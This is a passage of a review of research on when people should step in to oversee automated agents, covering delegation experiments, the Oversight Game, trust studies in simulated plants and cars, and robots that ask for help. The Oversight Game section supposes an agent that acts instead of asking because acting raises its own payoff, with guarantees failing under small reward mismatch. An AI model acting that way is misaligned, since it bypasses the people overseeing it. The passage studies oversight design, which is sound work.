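A selfish player passes on as little as possible, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set a minimum. Most players nevertheless passed on less when the principal set a minimum, and most principals chose not to set one. Many of the players who passed on less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Players also correctly believed that principals who set a minimum expected less from them.

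Whether control raises the total that players give depends on the mix of people. Suppose selfish players give 0 points without a required minimum and 10 with one, while generous players give 35 without a minimum and only 20 with one. Control then gains 10 points from each selfish player and loses 15 from each generous one, so it raises the total if more than 60% of players are selfish.

This may be why the findings differ between places. According to Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), the share of people who dislike control varies between laboratories in different countries. Some studies suggest that lost motivation seriously undermines control, and others that the benefits of control outweigh the lost motivation. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer suspect that a country's institutions affect how people react to control, but they say that systematic evidence was missing.

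A principal sets a minimum requirement before the work starts and never corrects the result, so the requirement is more like a spending limit on an AI agent than an intervention. The limit won't offend the agent, but it might offend the employee who runs the agent, especially if the company imposes it on him and not on his colleagues.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012) tested Aghion and Tirole's ideas more directly. A principal chose between keeping the right to pick a project and giving that right to another participant. Both players then decided how much to spend on finding out what the projects were worth, and whoever had authority could ignore the other's proposal. In some versions, where the other player's favourite project also paid the principal well, she lost little by handing over authority and gained from the other player's greater effort, so a principal who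 cared only about money would have delegated.

Principals often kept authority anyway. Those in control put in more effort than was worthwhile, and many of their subordinates put in too little. In a lecture on the same study, Fehr (2010) reported that a substantial minority of people without authority made no effort, even though this meant giving up money. He also reported that people more averse to losses were more likely to keep authority.

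Regret could explain why people in charge work too hard and subordinates do too little. A person in charge may want to avoid the regret of missing a project she could have found, while a subordinate may want to avoid the regret of seeing her discard his work.

Dessein and Holden (2021) cite this experiment as part of a large body of evidence that people delegate too little and will give up earnings to keep control. This is partly because people value deciding for its own sake. Dessein and Holden see this preference as a problem for firms, because the managers who decide how to divide authority may enjoy keeping it.

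Only half of these results are likely to carry over to AI agents. A machine won't stop trying because someone overrules it, but its supervisor is still a person, who may keep too many decisions and spend too long checking work she could have accepted. This is a reasonable prediction, not a finding, because in these studies too the participants were giving up authority to another person.

### Games between a person and a machine

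Baird and Maruping (2021), in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, brought the idea of delegation into research on information systems. Earlier work in that field mostly treated software as a tool that people use. They argue that some systems now act on their own initiative, so researchers should study how people and machines transfer tasks, and responsibility for the results, to each other. For example, a person may hand a booking to an agent, and the agent may hand back a choice it can't make.

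Under the framework, researchers study each side's abilities and preferences, how the sides judge each other before a transfer, and how they divide and coordinate the work. The framework does not predict how often a person should intervene, which requires a model that includes gains and losses.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the interaction between an existing agent and a person. At each step, the agent has an action ready and chooses whether to act or ask, while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. *Trust* here means choosing to let the agent proceed, so it is closer to reliance than to an attitude.

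| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The person can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the person can't override an agent that chooses to act. The researchers chose this rule to represent situations where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to study what would make an agent ask for help of its own accord. The game therefore covers requests for help but not interruptions.

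The main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting instead of asking can't harm the person by doing so. The conditions require the game to be a *potential game*, which means that whenever one player alone changes behaviour, that player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as a single shared quantity, the potential. Each side's payoff is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other side does.

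1. The agent switches from asking to acting in one situation, and its payoff rises. The agent's remainder depends only on the person's behaviour, which has not changed, so the potential must have risen by the same amount.
2. The person's payoff contains the same potential, so that part of it rises too.
3. The person's own remainder might fall, because it depends on what the agent does. Overman and Bayati rule this out by assuming that, apart from the effect on the potential, being asked less often never makes the person worse off. They call this the *ask-burden assumption*.

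Suppose the agent gains 3 points by acting without asking. The potential rises by 3, and under the assumption the person gains at least 3. But if she valued being asked, in itself, at 5 points, perhaps because she learned from the question or liked having a say, she would lose 2 points overall, so the guarantee fails for people like her.

The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. The hard part is making the agent's reward match what the person cares about. Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as specifications for designers to meet.

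They also show what happens if the match is imperfect. Suppose both sides' rewards differ from a common reward by at most 0.1 points per step, and future rewards lose 1% of their value with each step. A switch to acting that benefits the agent can then leave the person up to 40 points worse off. In one of their simulations, a safety violation carries a 50-point penalty, so the guarantee can be weak even when the mismatch looks small.

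In that simulation, Overman and Bayati first trained a program to find a quick route on a grid, then added lava in three places along it. A second program played the person, who could correct a dangerous move only by replacing it with a random safe one. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1 points. The two programs learned separately by trial and error. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, while their rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

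A second test used 144 scenarios in which a person gives an AI assistant vague instructions, such as a request to place a first cryptocurrency trade that doesn't specify an amount. Language models played both the assistant and the person. After training, the models handled 30 new scenarios as follows.

| | Agent asks | "Person" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

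These results show that two programs can learn to save oversight for the steps that need it, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that they are not evidence about people. They also built the scenarios so that asking and overseeing together always prevented a violation, whereas a real supervisor may misunderstand the question or approve the wrong action.

A person may also fail to step in because she doesn't know what the agent knows. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends the game to this case. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grab will probably topple the stack. The operator on the floor can't see this and knows only that such proposals are hazardous 30% of the time.

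A safe grab is worth 430 points to her on average and a hazardous one −840. Her expected value from letting the robot proceed is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points, so she would let it. She would stop it only if she thought the risk was above 34%. If she goes by this average even when the robot asks, asking loses 100 points without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack falls.

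If the operator and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has detected a hazard, she learns from the request that there is a hazard she couldn't see, and she stops the grab. She now loses 100 points in the hazardous case instead of 840, and her average payoff rises from 49 to 271. The robot doesn't know whether she cares more about safety or speed, but asking is worthwhile as long as it thinks there is more than a 12% chance that she has the priorities assumed here.

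The operator still intervenes in only 30% of cases, so the example is compatible with intervening rarely. But it shows that an operator can't rely only on an agent's average record when the agent has information about the particular case. Tong's solution also depends on the robot's requests being reliable. If the robot asked about every shelf, the operator would learn nothing from a request. She would let every grab go ahead, and after the 100-point deduction for asking, her average payoff would be −51 points, worse than if the robot never asked.

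## The case that trust should follow the agent's record

The operator in Tong's warehouse example knows that 30% of the robot's fast grabs are hazardous. Someone who has just started using an agent doesn't know how reliable it is and has to estimate this from what it does. On the third view, trust is this running estimate of the agent's competence, and a person steps in when the estimate falls below her confidence in her own ability to do the task. The right frequency of intervention therefore depends on the agent. A supervisor should interrupt a poor agent often and a good one rarely, and adjust as she learns more.

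Experiments support much of the claim that people's trust follows an agent's record. The advice that trust should follow the record is harder to apply than it looks, because a supervisor who takes over a task may not find out how well the agent would have done it.

### The pasteurisation plant experiments

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments from Lee's doctoral research with Neville Moray. The experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. Three automatic controllers ran parts of the plant, and operators could do the same work by hand instead.

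In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray made a pump fail during one trial on one day and during every trial on another day, according to Dekarske and colleagues. Operators rated their trust on a ten-point scale.

After a one-off failure, trust fell and then recovered over several trials. Lee and See explain that when a fault continued, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to compensate for it. Trust also did not fully recover after the automation became more reliable.

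Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation, which in simplified form is

trust now = *φ* × trust after the last trial + effect of performance + effect of faults + random variation.

Trust in each trial depends on performance and faults in that trial and the one before. The number *φ* determines how long an old experience matters. Suppose *φ* is 0.6, an operator's usual trust is 8, and one failure lowers it to 5. If nothing else goes wrong, 60% of the shortfall remains after each further trial, so her trust rises to 6.2, then 6.9, then 7.4.

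Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) reviewed this work for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*. They conclude that operators start each session with a certain level of trust, which only their one or two latest experiences then affect. Relying on so few experiences wastes most of the evidence if an automated controller's ability never changes. It makes more sense if the controller may have broken down since yesterday or its makers keep altering it, because older results are then a poor guide.

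Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions may have biased the ratings. Operators were told that they would assess the plant's performance and that trust was one of the four criteria. This may have encouraged them to make their trust ratings follow performance, which is the result the third view predicts.

An agent's record also shows people how predictable its errors are, which a success rate leaves out. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. Operators can correct for a pump that always delivers a fifth too little, but not for one that varies at random.

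Air traffic controllers came to rely on an alert for aircraft flying too close together even though they knew it had reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust such a tool as long as they understand its limitations and see its benefits. They also describe a simulation in which controllers trusted an aid less after it missed a conflict between aircraft than after it gave a false alarm, apparently because a miss is more dangerous. Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time may therefore deserve different amounts of trust if one fails harmlessly on a known kind of task and the other fails badly and without warning.

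### Trust compared with self-confidence

In Lee's second experiment, operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their ability to control the plant by hand. They tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and automatic control when their trust was higher.

Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust in the controller from 8 to 5. The first rates her own ability at 6, so she takes over. The second rates hers at 3 and leaves it running. They have lost the same amount of trust, which is another reason not to measure distrust by counting takeovers.

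A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the three controllers. A third experiment repeated the result with different faults and showed that the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. Part of the variation the model explained therefore came from preferences operators already had, which were unrelated to the controllers' record.

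Trust and self-confidence also change for different reasons. According to Kelly and colleagues, properties of the system lower trust, whereas an operator's experience of accidents lowers her self-confidence. A supervisor could therefore judge an agent perfectly and still intervene too often because she overrates herself. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic system, although its performance was based on their behaviour and was exactly as good. To decide when to intervene, a supervisor needs a comparable record of her own work as well as the agent's record.

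Comparing trust with self-confidence does not easily explain another result from the plant. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Switching took no more keystrokes than continuing, so effort does not explain this. Lee and Moray attribute it to a bias towards persisting with manual control. People may be better at taking a task back from a failing agent than at returning it when they are failing themselves.

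### How takeovers hide the evidence

Suppose an agent succeeds either 95% or 80% of the time, and the supervisor thinks each equally likely at first. If she watches it succeed ten times in a row, the probability that it is the better agent rises to

0.95¹⁰ / (0.95¹⁰ + 0.80¹⁰) ≈ 85%.

If she instead takes over in five of the ten trials before the result is known, and the agent succeeds in the other five, the probability reaches only about 70%. The agent may have been just as good in both cases, but her takeovers removed half of the evidence that would have justified intervening less often.

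Suppose she wants to be at least 80% sure that she has the better agent before she leaves it alone. She then needs to see nine successes. If the agent succeeds at every attempt it finishes, how long this takes depends on how often she steps in.

| Share of trials she takes over | Trials until she is 80% sure |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Half | 18 |
| Nine in ten | 90 |
| All | Never |

The calculation assumes that she chooses trials without regard to difficulty. If she always takes over the hard ones, she will learn little about how the agent handles hard tasks, even from 90 trials. The calculation also leaves out any direct effect of a takeover on trust, which driving and robot studies have measured.

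A failure is much stronger evidence than a success here. A success is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, times as likely from the better agent, while a failure is four times as likely from the worse one, so one failure cancels about eight successes. People often lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, and Lee and See note that bad experiences generally affect trust more than good ones. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would also lose trust in a fairly reliable agent quickly and regain it slowly.

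A supervisor who compares her trust in an agent with her confidence in herself may also never learn how good the agent is. Suppose she succeeds 90% of the time and thinks the agent's success rate is equally likely to be 80% or 95%. She expects it to succeed 87.5% of the time, so she takes over every task and learns nothing about the agent. If she had let it try five tasks and it had succeeded each time, her estimate would have risen to about 90.5%, and she would have had reason to let it continue.

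On average, those five trials would have added only an eighth of a failed task. If the agent is the better one, using it afterwards would prevent 50 failures in every 1,000 tasks. Five trials are a weak test, since the worse agent would also pass about a third of the time, but she can keep watching. On the third view, she therefore has a reason to sometimes let a new agent continue even when she expects to do slightly better herself, if a failure would do little damage.

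Lee and See describe the same loop for automation in general. People rarely use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust is unlikely to grow. Lee and See suggest this is one reason operators' trust in the plant did not fully recover. The problem depends on what the machine does. People who ignore a detection aid's advice can still see which targets it marks, but people who control a pump by hand can't see how the automatic controller would have performed.

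High trust can also reduce what people learn about an agent. Muir and Moray found that operators used only the automation they trusted, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. Trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults, because nobody is watching when they occur. A supervisor who wants an accurate estimate of the agent's reliability has to let it finish and then check the result. With a coding agent, she could let it work on a separate copy of the program, run the tests, and then decide whether to keep its version or write her own.

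People may also trust an agent before it has a record. Muir and Moray reported that operators' trust rested first on faith, then on dependability, and last on predictability. However, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates on a simulated pasteuriser and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

### How closely beliefs follow accuracy

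*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's beliefs about an AI assistant keep up with its performance. The researchers recruited 240 American adults, each of whom did three tasks in random order with what appeared to be the same assistant. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time when judging the grammar of sentences, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

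For each of the ten questions in a task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. Either way, they then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. Taking over therefore didn't hide the assistant's performance from them, so any lag in their beliefs about it must have had another cause.

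How far a belief should move depends on how firmly the person holds it. Before each task, the researchers therefore asked each person how reliable she would think the assistant was if its next answer was right, and if it was wrong. If her estimate would change little, she holds it firmly, as if she had already seen many answers. If she thinks the assistant is right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten answers, one correct answer should raise her estimate by (1 − 0.6)/11, or 3.6 percentage points.

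Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as this method prescribes. The main estimate was 52% of the prescribed change, and other ways of handling inconsistent answers gave 47% to 49%. The prescribed change was based largely on participants' own statements about how they would react, so they changed their minds less than they had predicted.

The lag matters most when someone starts with a badly wrong belief. Suppose a person expects the assistant to get 70% of grammar questions right, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. After she sees three right answers out of ten, her estimate should fall to 50%. If she updates at half speed, it falls only to 60%, twice the assistant's true accuracy of 30%.

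Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For each 10-point increase in a person's final estimate of the assistant's accuracy on one task, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher (4 in a simpler analysis). Someone who finished a task believing the assistant was right 85% of the time would therefore start the next about 12 points higher than someone who believed it was right 45% of the time. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task had no further effect once the researchers accounted for these beliefs.

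Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as a mistake, because a rational person would start afresh with each one. That standard seems too strict. A person who has seen an assistant plan trips well has learned something about how carefully it was built, and may reasonably expect it to be a little better at grammar too. The carry-over is harmful when it leads her to delegate a task that the assistant does badly, which could easily happen in this experiment.

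In the plant, by contrast, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar but independent controllers. But Muir and Moray found that distrust could spread from a pump's display to its control system. People may generalise within whatever they regard as one machine, which would explain why beliefs carry over when a single assistant does everything.

People's choices to delegate fit the plant results well. In an analysis that included both measures, each 10-point rise in people's belief in the assistant's accuracy increased the odds of delegating by about 21%, and each 10-point rise in self-confidence reduced them by about 14%. People also generally delegated more in the trip and picture tasks than in grammar, where the assistant was worst. So their behaviour partly followed the assistant's record, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

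Participants' estimates already differed before they had seen any evidence. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation was associated with a first estimate about 8 points higher. Such differences persist when people update slowly, so two people who see the same answers can continue to disagree about when to step in.

These were quick choices with immediate and certain feedback. A user of an AI agent may not learn for weeks that its report contained an error, so her beliefs about the agent could lag further behind its actual performance.

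### High trust with continued checking

The main objection to the third view is that people often keep control even when an agent's record has earned their trust. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) studied 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them in computing. Each answered seven questions about the order of events in short videos and then inspected an AI's answer. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 4 and said whether, to summarise a similar video in future, they would reject its help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully.

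| Choice | Trust 0 | Trust 1 | Trust 2 | Trust 3 | Trust 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 2 | 30 | 56 | 26 | 0 |
| Use and verify | 0 | 20 | 64 | 109 | 37 |
| Delegate fully | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 27 |

Trust and delegation had a correlation of 0.52 across the 392 trials. Chiatti and colleagues count ratings of 3 and 4 as high trust, which covers 217 trials. In 172 of these (79.3%), the students kept control by rejecting or verifying. They delegated fully despite low trust in only three trials.

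The 79.3% figure understates how much trust mattered. When a student's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. No student rejected the AI when giving it the top trust rating. Students chose full delegation in 42% of the cases where they gave the top rating, compared with 12% of the cases where they gave a 3.

Students also retained control mostly by verifying, in 146 of the 172 trials. Verifying lets the agent finish without intervention, so the supervisor sees evidence that an early takeover would have hidden. A supervisor can therefore check everything at first and still let trust follow the agent's record. The 26 rejections at high trust are harder to reconcile with this approach, although these students may have trusted themselves more than the agent.

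A supervisor can be right to trust an agent highly and still have good reason to check its work if a mistake would do enough harm. In the calculation about rare disasters, a two-minute check could be worthwhile even for an agent that succeeded 99.9% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to stakes in this way. Kelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took longer to return to automation after a failure when the risk was high. But high stakes can't easily explain the students' caution, because they only said what they would do in future and neither did the checking nor suffered from any mistakes. They may have chosen verification because it seemed responsible, and might have found it less appealing after a few hours of checking summaries.

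The result does not show poor calibration either. Calibration is how well trust matches what the agent can do, whereas the 79.3% compares trust with intended behaviour. The 13 students assigned to see deliberate errors had much lower odds of choosing stronger delegation, which suggests that they responded to what they saw, but the group was too small for a precise estimate. To tell excessive checking from sensible checking, researchers would need to know how often the AI was wrong, how long each check took, and how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

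The students' odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task, even after the researchers adjusted for trust, which showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues treat this as exploratory and can't say whether the students had learned the task, become more comfortable with the AI or grown tired. The pattern would be worrying if it also appeared in real work, because the students may have been giving up control out of tiredness, without any new evidence that the AI deserved it.

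## What a takeover does to trust afterwards

A takeover hides evidence about how good the agent is, but it could also directly change how much the supervisor trusts it. A supervisor who steps in to prevent a crash may trust the agent less because it needed her help, or more because she knows she can handle its failures. It may also matter who starts the handover, since she learns that the agent has reached a limit when it asks for help, but relies on her judgement that it was about to fail when she interrupts.

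People who already distrust an agent are more likely to take over, so low trust after a takeover does not prove that the takeover lowered it. Driving studies partly avoid this problem because the car, not the driver, controls whether and when a takeover request occurs.

### Takeover requests in driving simulators

A car with *conditional automation* drives itself on some roads. The driver can do something else but must take the wheel when the car signals. In a German simulator experiment, 31 drivers played Tetris on a tablet while such a car overtook slower traffic on a motorway. The car signalled twice for each driver to take over. Between the two signals, the car malfunctioned for 16 of the drivers, slowing down and stopping at the roadside by itself. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a short questionnaire after each overtaking manoeuvre and each takeover.

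A second experiment, with 47 drivers, left out the takeover requests and tested whether an explanation changes how people react to a malfunction. The researchers told about half the drivers beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These drivers also went through such a stop in practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

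| Event | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust after more automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request (31 drivers) | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Second takeover request (31 drivers) | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Malfunction, first experiment (16 drivers) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction without explanation, second experiment (11 drivers) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction with explanation, second experiment (12 drivers) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

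After the first request, trust fell by about a quarter of a point and had recovered by the next rating. The malfunction in the same experiment lowered trust by more than twice as much, but by the end of the main drive, drivers who had experienced it trusted the car about as much as those who had not.

Trust did not recover after the second request, which is weak evidence that repeated takeovers do lasting damage. The drivers gave only one more rating before the experiment ended, using a longer version of the questionnaire. When the researchers had used that version halfway through the drive, trust dipped slightly even among drivers who had experienced no malfunction. Hergeth and colleagues found no lasting decrease in trust after repeated requests in a 2015 driving study.

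Every driver in the first experiment received both requests, so there was no comparison group that drove the same route without them. Drivers also gave the rating just after each takeover, while the automation was off, so part of the dip may reflect how people feel about a car that is not driving itself at that moment.

The explanation seems to have limited the loss of trust. Trust fell by 0.47 points among drivers given no explanation and by 0.08 among those given one. Hearing about the car's weakness did not significantly lower trust at the start. However, the groups were very small, and the researchers tested for a drop within each group instead of comparing the two drops. The drivers given the explanation had also practised an emergency stop, which could have had the same effect. But drivers in the first experiment had practised one without being told why, and their trust still fell,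 so the explanation probably mattered more than the practice.

This result fits the view that people base their trust on the agent's record. A driver who already expects the car to stop when its sensors fail learns little about the car when it stops. The same may be true of takeover requests, but the researchers explained only malfunctions to drivers.

### Whether the number of requests matters

*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 59 university students who each drove through eight events in a simulator, with hazards such as a deer on the road and a bus that stopped suddenly. For one group, all eight takeover requests were justified. For a second, four of the eight were false alarms. For a third, the car failed to detect four of the hazards and gave no warning. Drivers rated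 their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds.

| Group | Justified requests | False alarms | Hazards without a request | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7.97 |
| False alarms | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7.70 |
| Misses | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5.60 |

The drivers who experienced misses received the fewest requests, yet they trusted the car significantly less than either of the other groups did. The small difference in trust between the true-alarm and false-alarm groups could easily be due to chance. Trust depended far more on what drivers learned about the car from a request, or from its absence, than on the number of requests, which is good evidence against the idea that each request lowers trust by a fixed amount.

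The false-alarm result is less general than it looks. The researchers had told participants that the car could give false alarms, and a false alarm only made them pause a game they could resume afterwards. Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse of automation mostly on false alarms, but four false alarms in half an hour may be too few to cause it. A driver who takes the wheel unnecessarily every day for a year might well switch the system off.

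*Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, by Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, did vary the number of takeover requests. Twenty drivers each made two half-hour drives in a large moving simulator. Both drives included a work zone, missing lane lines, a sharp curve, a slow vehicle and a motorway exit. The more capable car handled the first three by itself and issued a takeover request at each of the other two, while the less capable car issued one at all five. Drivers rated their comfort eight times per drive, and these ratings served as an approximation of trust.

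Some drivers were comfortable from the start, some became comfortable gradually, and others began uneasy and then levelled off. The order in which drivers met the more and less capable cars made no significant difference to these patterns, but with only 20 drivers, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Schwarz and colleagues also found that drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds after taking the wheel before their driving returned to normal, so frequent takeover requests have a drawback even if drivers keep trusting the car.

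The drive with more requests also used a less capable car, which gave 5 seconds' warning of the slow vehicle instead of 10. If comfort had differed between the two drives, nobody could have told whether the cause was the number of requests, the car's ability or the shorter warning.

None of these experiments varies only how often the car requests a takeover. This is hard to do because, on the same road, a car that makes more requests must either be less capable or be making unnecessary ones. One solution is to vary the road. Two groups could use the same car and learn that it can't handle work zones, and then one group could drive through two work zones and the other through eight. Every request would be necessary and the car would be equally capable for both groups, so a difference in trust would more plausibly come from the number of takeovers.

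### Requests and interruptions with the same robot

The driving studies provide little evidence about interruptions, because nearly all their takeovers followed a request. The grocery experiment included both requested takeovers and interruptions, but Mangalindan and colleagues gave interruptions the same label as failures. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) estimated the effect of interruptions separately in a related experiment, reported in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*.

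Eleven college students each supervised the simulated robot through 60 attempts to collect an object, while also trying to keep a cursor inside a moving ball on another screen. Half the objects were hard to reach because an obstacle blocked the direct path. When the robot worked alone, it collected 75% of the hard objects and 96% of the easy ones. It asked for help at random, on 30% of hard trials and 10% of easy ones. Participants rated their trust on an 11-point scale after every trial.

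Averaged over all trials, trust was 7.37 after a success, 7.03 after a request for help, 6.6 after a failure and 6.17 after an interruption. Mangalindan and Srivastava then fitted a model in which

next trust = 0.92 × trust + effect of the event + random variation.

| Event | Mean trust afterwards, hard trials | Effect in the model, hard trials | Predicted next trust if trust was 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
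| Success | 7.36 | +0.78 | 7.22 |
| Request for help | 6.98 | +0.52 | 6.96 |
| Failure | 6.68 | −0.43 | 6.01 |
| Interruption | 6.29 | −0.12 | 6.32 |

The model uses the same estimate for interruptions on hard and easy trials. An event with a positive effect can still lower trust, because trust loses 8% of its value at every trial before the effect is added. When trust is at 7, an event needs an effect of 0.56 to keep it there. A request has an effect of 0.52, so it leaves trust almost unchanged.

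Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can increase and repair trust. In their model, it does so only for people whose trust is below 6.5, the level at which a gain of 0.52 equals the 8% loss. On easy trials, where the gain is 0.26, asking lowers trust for anyone whose trust is above about 3.3. This makes sense because a robot that asks for help with an easy object looks less able than one that asks only about hard ones.

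The model also predicts where trust would settle if the same pattern continued for a long time. Trust stops changing when the average effect equals 8% of the current trust level. For a supervisor who sees only hard objects and never interrupts, the average effect is 0.75 × 0.78 − 0.25 × 0.43 = 0.478, so trust settles at 0.478/0.08, or about 6.0.

| What happens on hard trials | Long-run trust |
|---|---|
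| The robot always works alone | 6.0 |
| The robot asks for help in one trial in five | 6.1 |
| The supervisor interrupts one trial in five, chosen at random | 4.5 |
| The supervisor interrupts one trial in five, always when the robot would have failed | 6.7 |

Interrupting trials at random lowers long-run trust by about 1.5 points. The interruption itself causes only 0.3 points of this loss. The other 1.2 points come from replacing attempts that would usually have succeeded and raised trust. A supervisor who interrupts at the right moments loses none of those successes and avoids most of the failures, so in the model she ends up trusting the robot more than if she had never stepped in. Her trust would then be too high for the robot's ability, which is still 75%.

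The model predicts that trust falls from 7 to 6.3 when the supervisor interrupts before the outcome is known. On a strict version of the record view, trust should not change, because she has learned nothing new. But she watches the arm move before she interrupts, and if it seems to be heading for an obstacle, she has learned about the robot from that movement. The predicted fall also depends on the model's assumption that trust fades at the same rate whatever happens.

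### Whether interruptions lower trust or reveal it

The main weakness of the result about interruptions is that participants chose when to interrupt, whereas the robot asked for help at random. Someone who reports low trust after interrupting may have interrupted because their trust was already low.

On hard trials, average trust was lower after interruptions than after failures (6.29 against 6.68). But the model, which accounts for trust before the trial, estimates that an interruption harms trust less than a failure does. The two results most likely differ because people who interrupted began the trial with less trust than those who let the robot continue and saw it fail. With 11 participants and probably 50 or 60 interruptions in total, chance could also explain some of the difference.

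Including earlier trust in the model only partly solves the problem. Suppose a supervisor starts a trial with trust at 7 and loses a point when she sees the gripper drift towards a shelf. She then interrupts and reports 6. The drift caused both the loss of trust and the interruption, but the model counts the whole loss as an effect of the interruption. Lasting differences between people can also distort the estimate. If one participant always trusts the robot less than the others and interrupts it more, a single model for all 11 may count part of her usual caution as an effect of interrupting.

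The evidence about requests is stronger because the robot made them at random. The fair comparison is between all hard trials in which the robot asked and all those in which it tried by itself, whether it succeeded, failed or was interrupted. Trust averaged 7.0 after requests and about 7.0 after attempts, if supervisors interrupted about one hard attempt in five, as the overall rate roughly implies. For a robot that succeeds three times in four, asking therefore seems to leave trust at about the same level as trying by itself.

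Requests also gave participants time to finish following the ball before they helped, because the robot stayed still after asking. When participants interrupted the robot, they had to switch tasks immediately, and they missed the target score on their own task every time.

### Robots that ask when trust is low

Both Michigan State studies later tested a robot that decides when to ask by estimating the supervisor's trust from her behaviour. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the scoring. By the earlier calculation, interrupting the robot raises the score only if its chance of success is below 57%. A request earns 1 point rather than the 0 for an interruption, so asking is better than an undisturbed attempt only if that chance is below 5/7, or 71%.

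With hard objects the chance is 75%, so the robot should never ask a supervisor who will leave it alone. But if she interrupts with probability *q*, an attempt is worth only 1.25(1 − *q*) points. Asking is worth 1 point, so the robot does better to ask when *q* is above 20%.

At the interruption rates that Mangalindan and colleagues estimated (6% with high trust, 57% with low), attempting a hard object is worth about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. Under their policy, the robot never asks about easy objects, and it asks about hard ones when it estimates the probability of high trust to be below about 73%. The researchers' program found this threshold by looking many trials ahead, but considering just one trial gives the same number: 1.18 × 0.73 + 0.54 × 0.27 is about 1.

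The case for asking therefore doesn't depend on a request repairing trust, and the evidence that it does is weak. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate a 13% chance, plus or minus 17 percentage points, that a request on a hard trial changes low trust to high. Their estimate for a success on a hard trial is 64%, also with a large error. In their model, a success on an easy trial doesn't restore trust at all, and a failure on an easy trial damages trust more than a failure on a hard one. Succeeding at a difficult task would therefore be a robot's best way to regain trust, if the supervisor lets it try.

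New participants tested the policy, each working in random order with a robot that never asked and one that asked when its estimate of trust was low. Among the 18 people whose data were analysed, the median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the one that never did. The robot that asked also collected more objects by itself and was interrupted fewer times.

If the robot succeeded as often as in the earlier experiment, a supervisor who never interrupted it would have earned about 81 points on average, even without any requests. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from supervisors making fewer unnecessary interruptions. Telling them that interrupting was rarely worthwhile under this scoring might have worked as well, but nobody tested that.

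Trust was also higher after working with the robot that asked. The average score on a 14-item questionnaire was 44 before the experiment, 44.9 after working with the robot that never asked, and 50.7 after working with the one that did. Because the researchers set the robot's behaviour, participants' low trust can't explain this difference. This is better evidence than the correlation between interruptions and low trust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking. A robot that hands over hard objects also fails less often in front of the supervisor, and seeing fewer failures would raise trust by itself.

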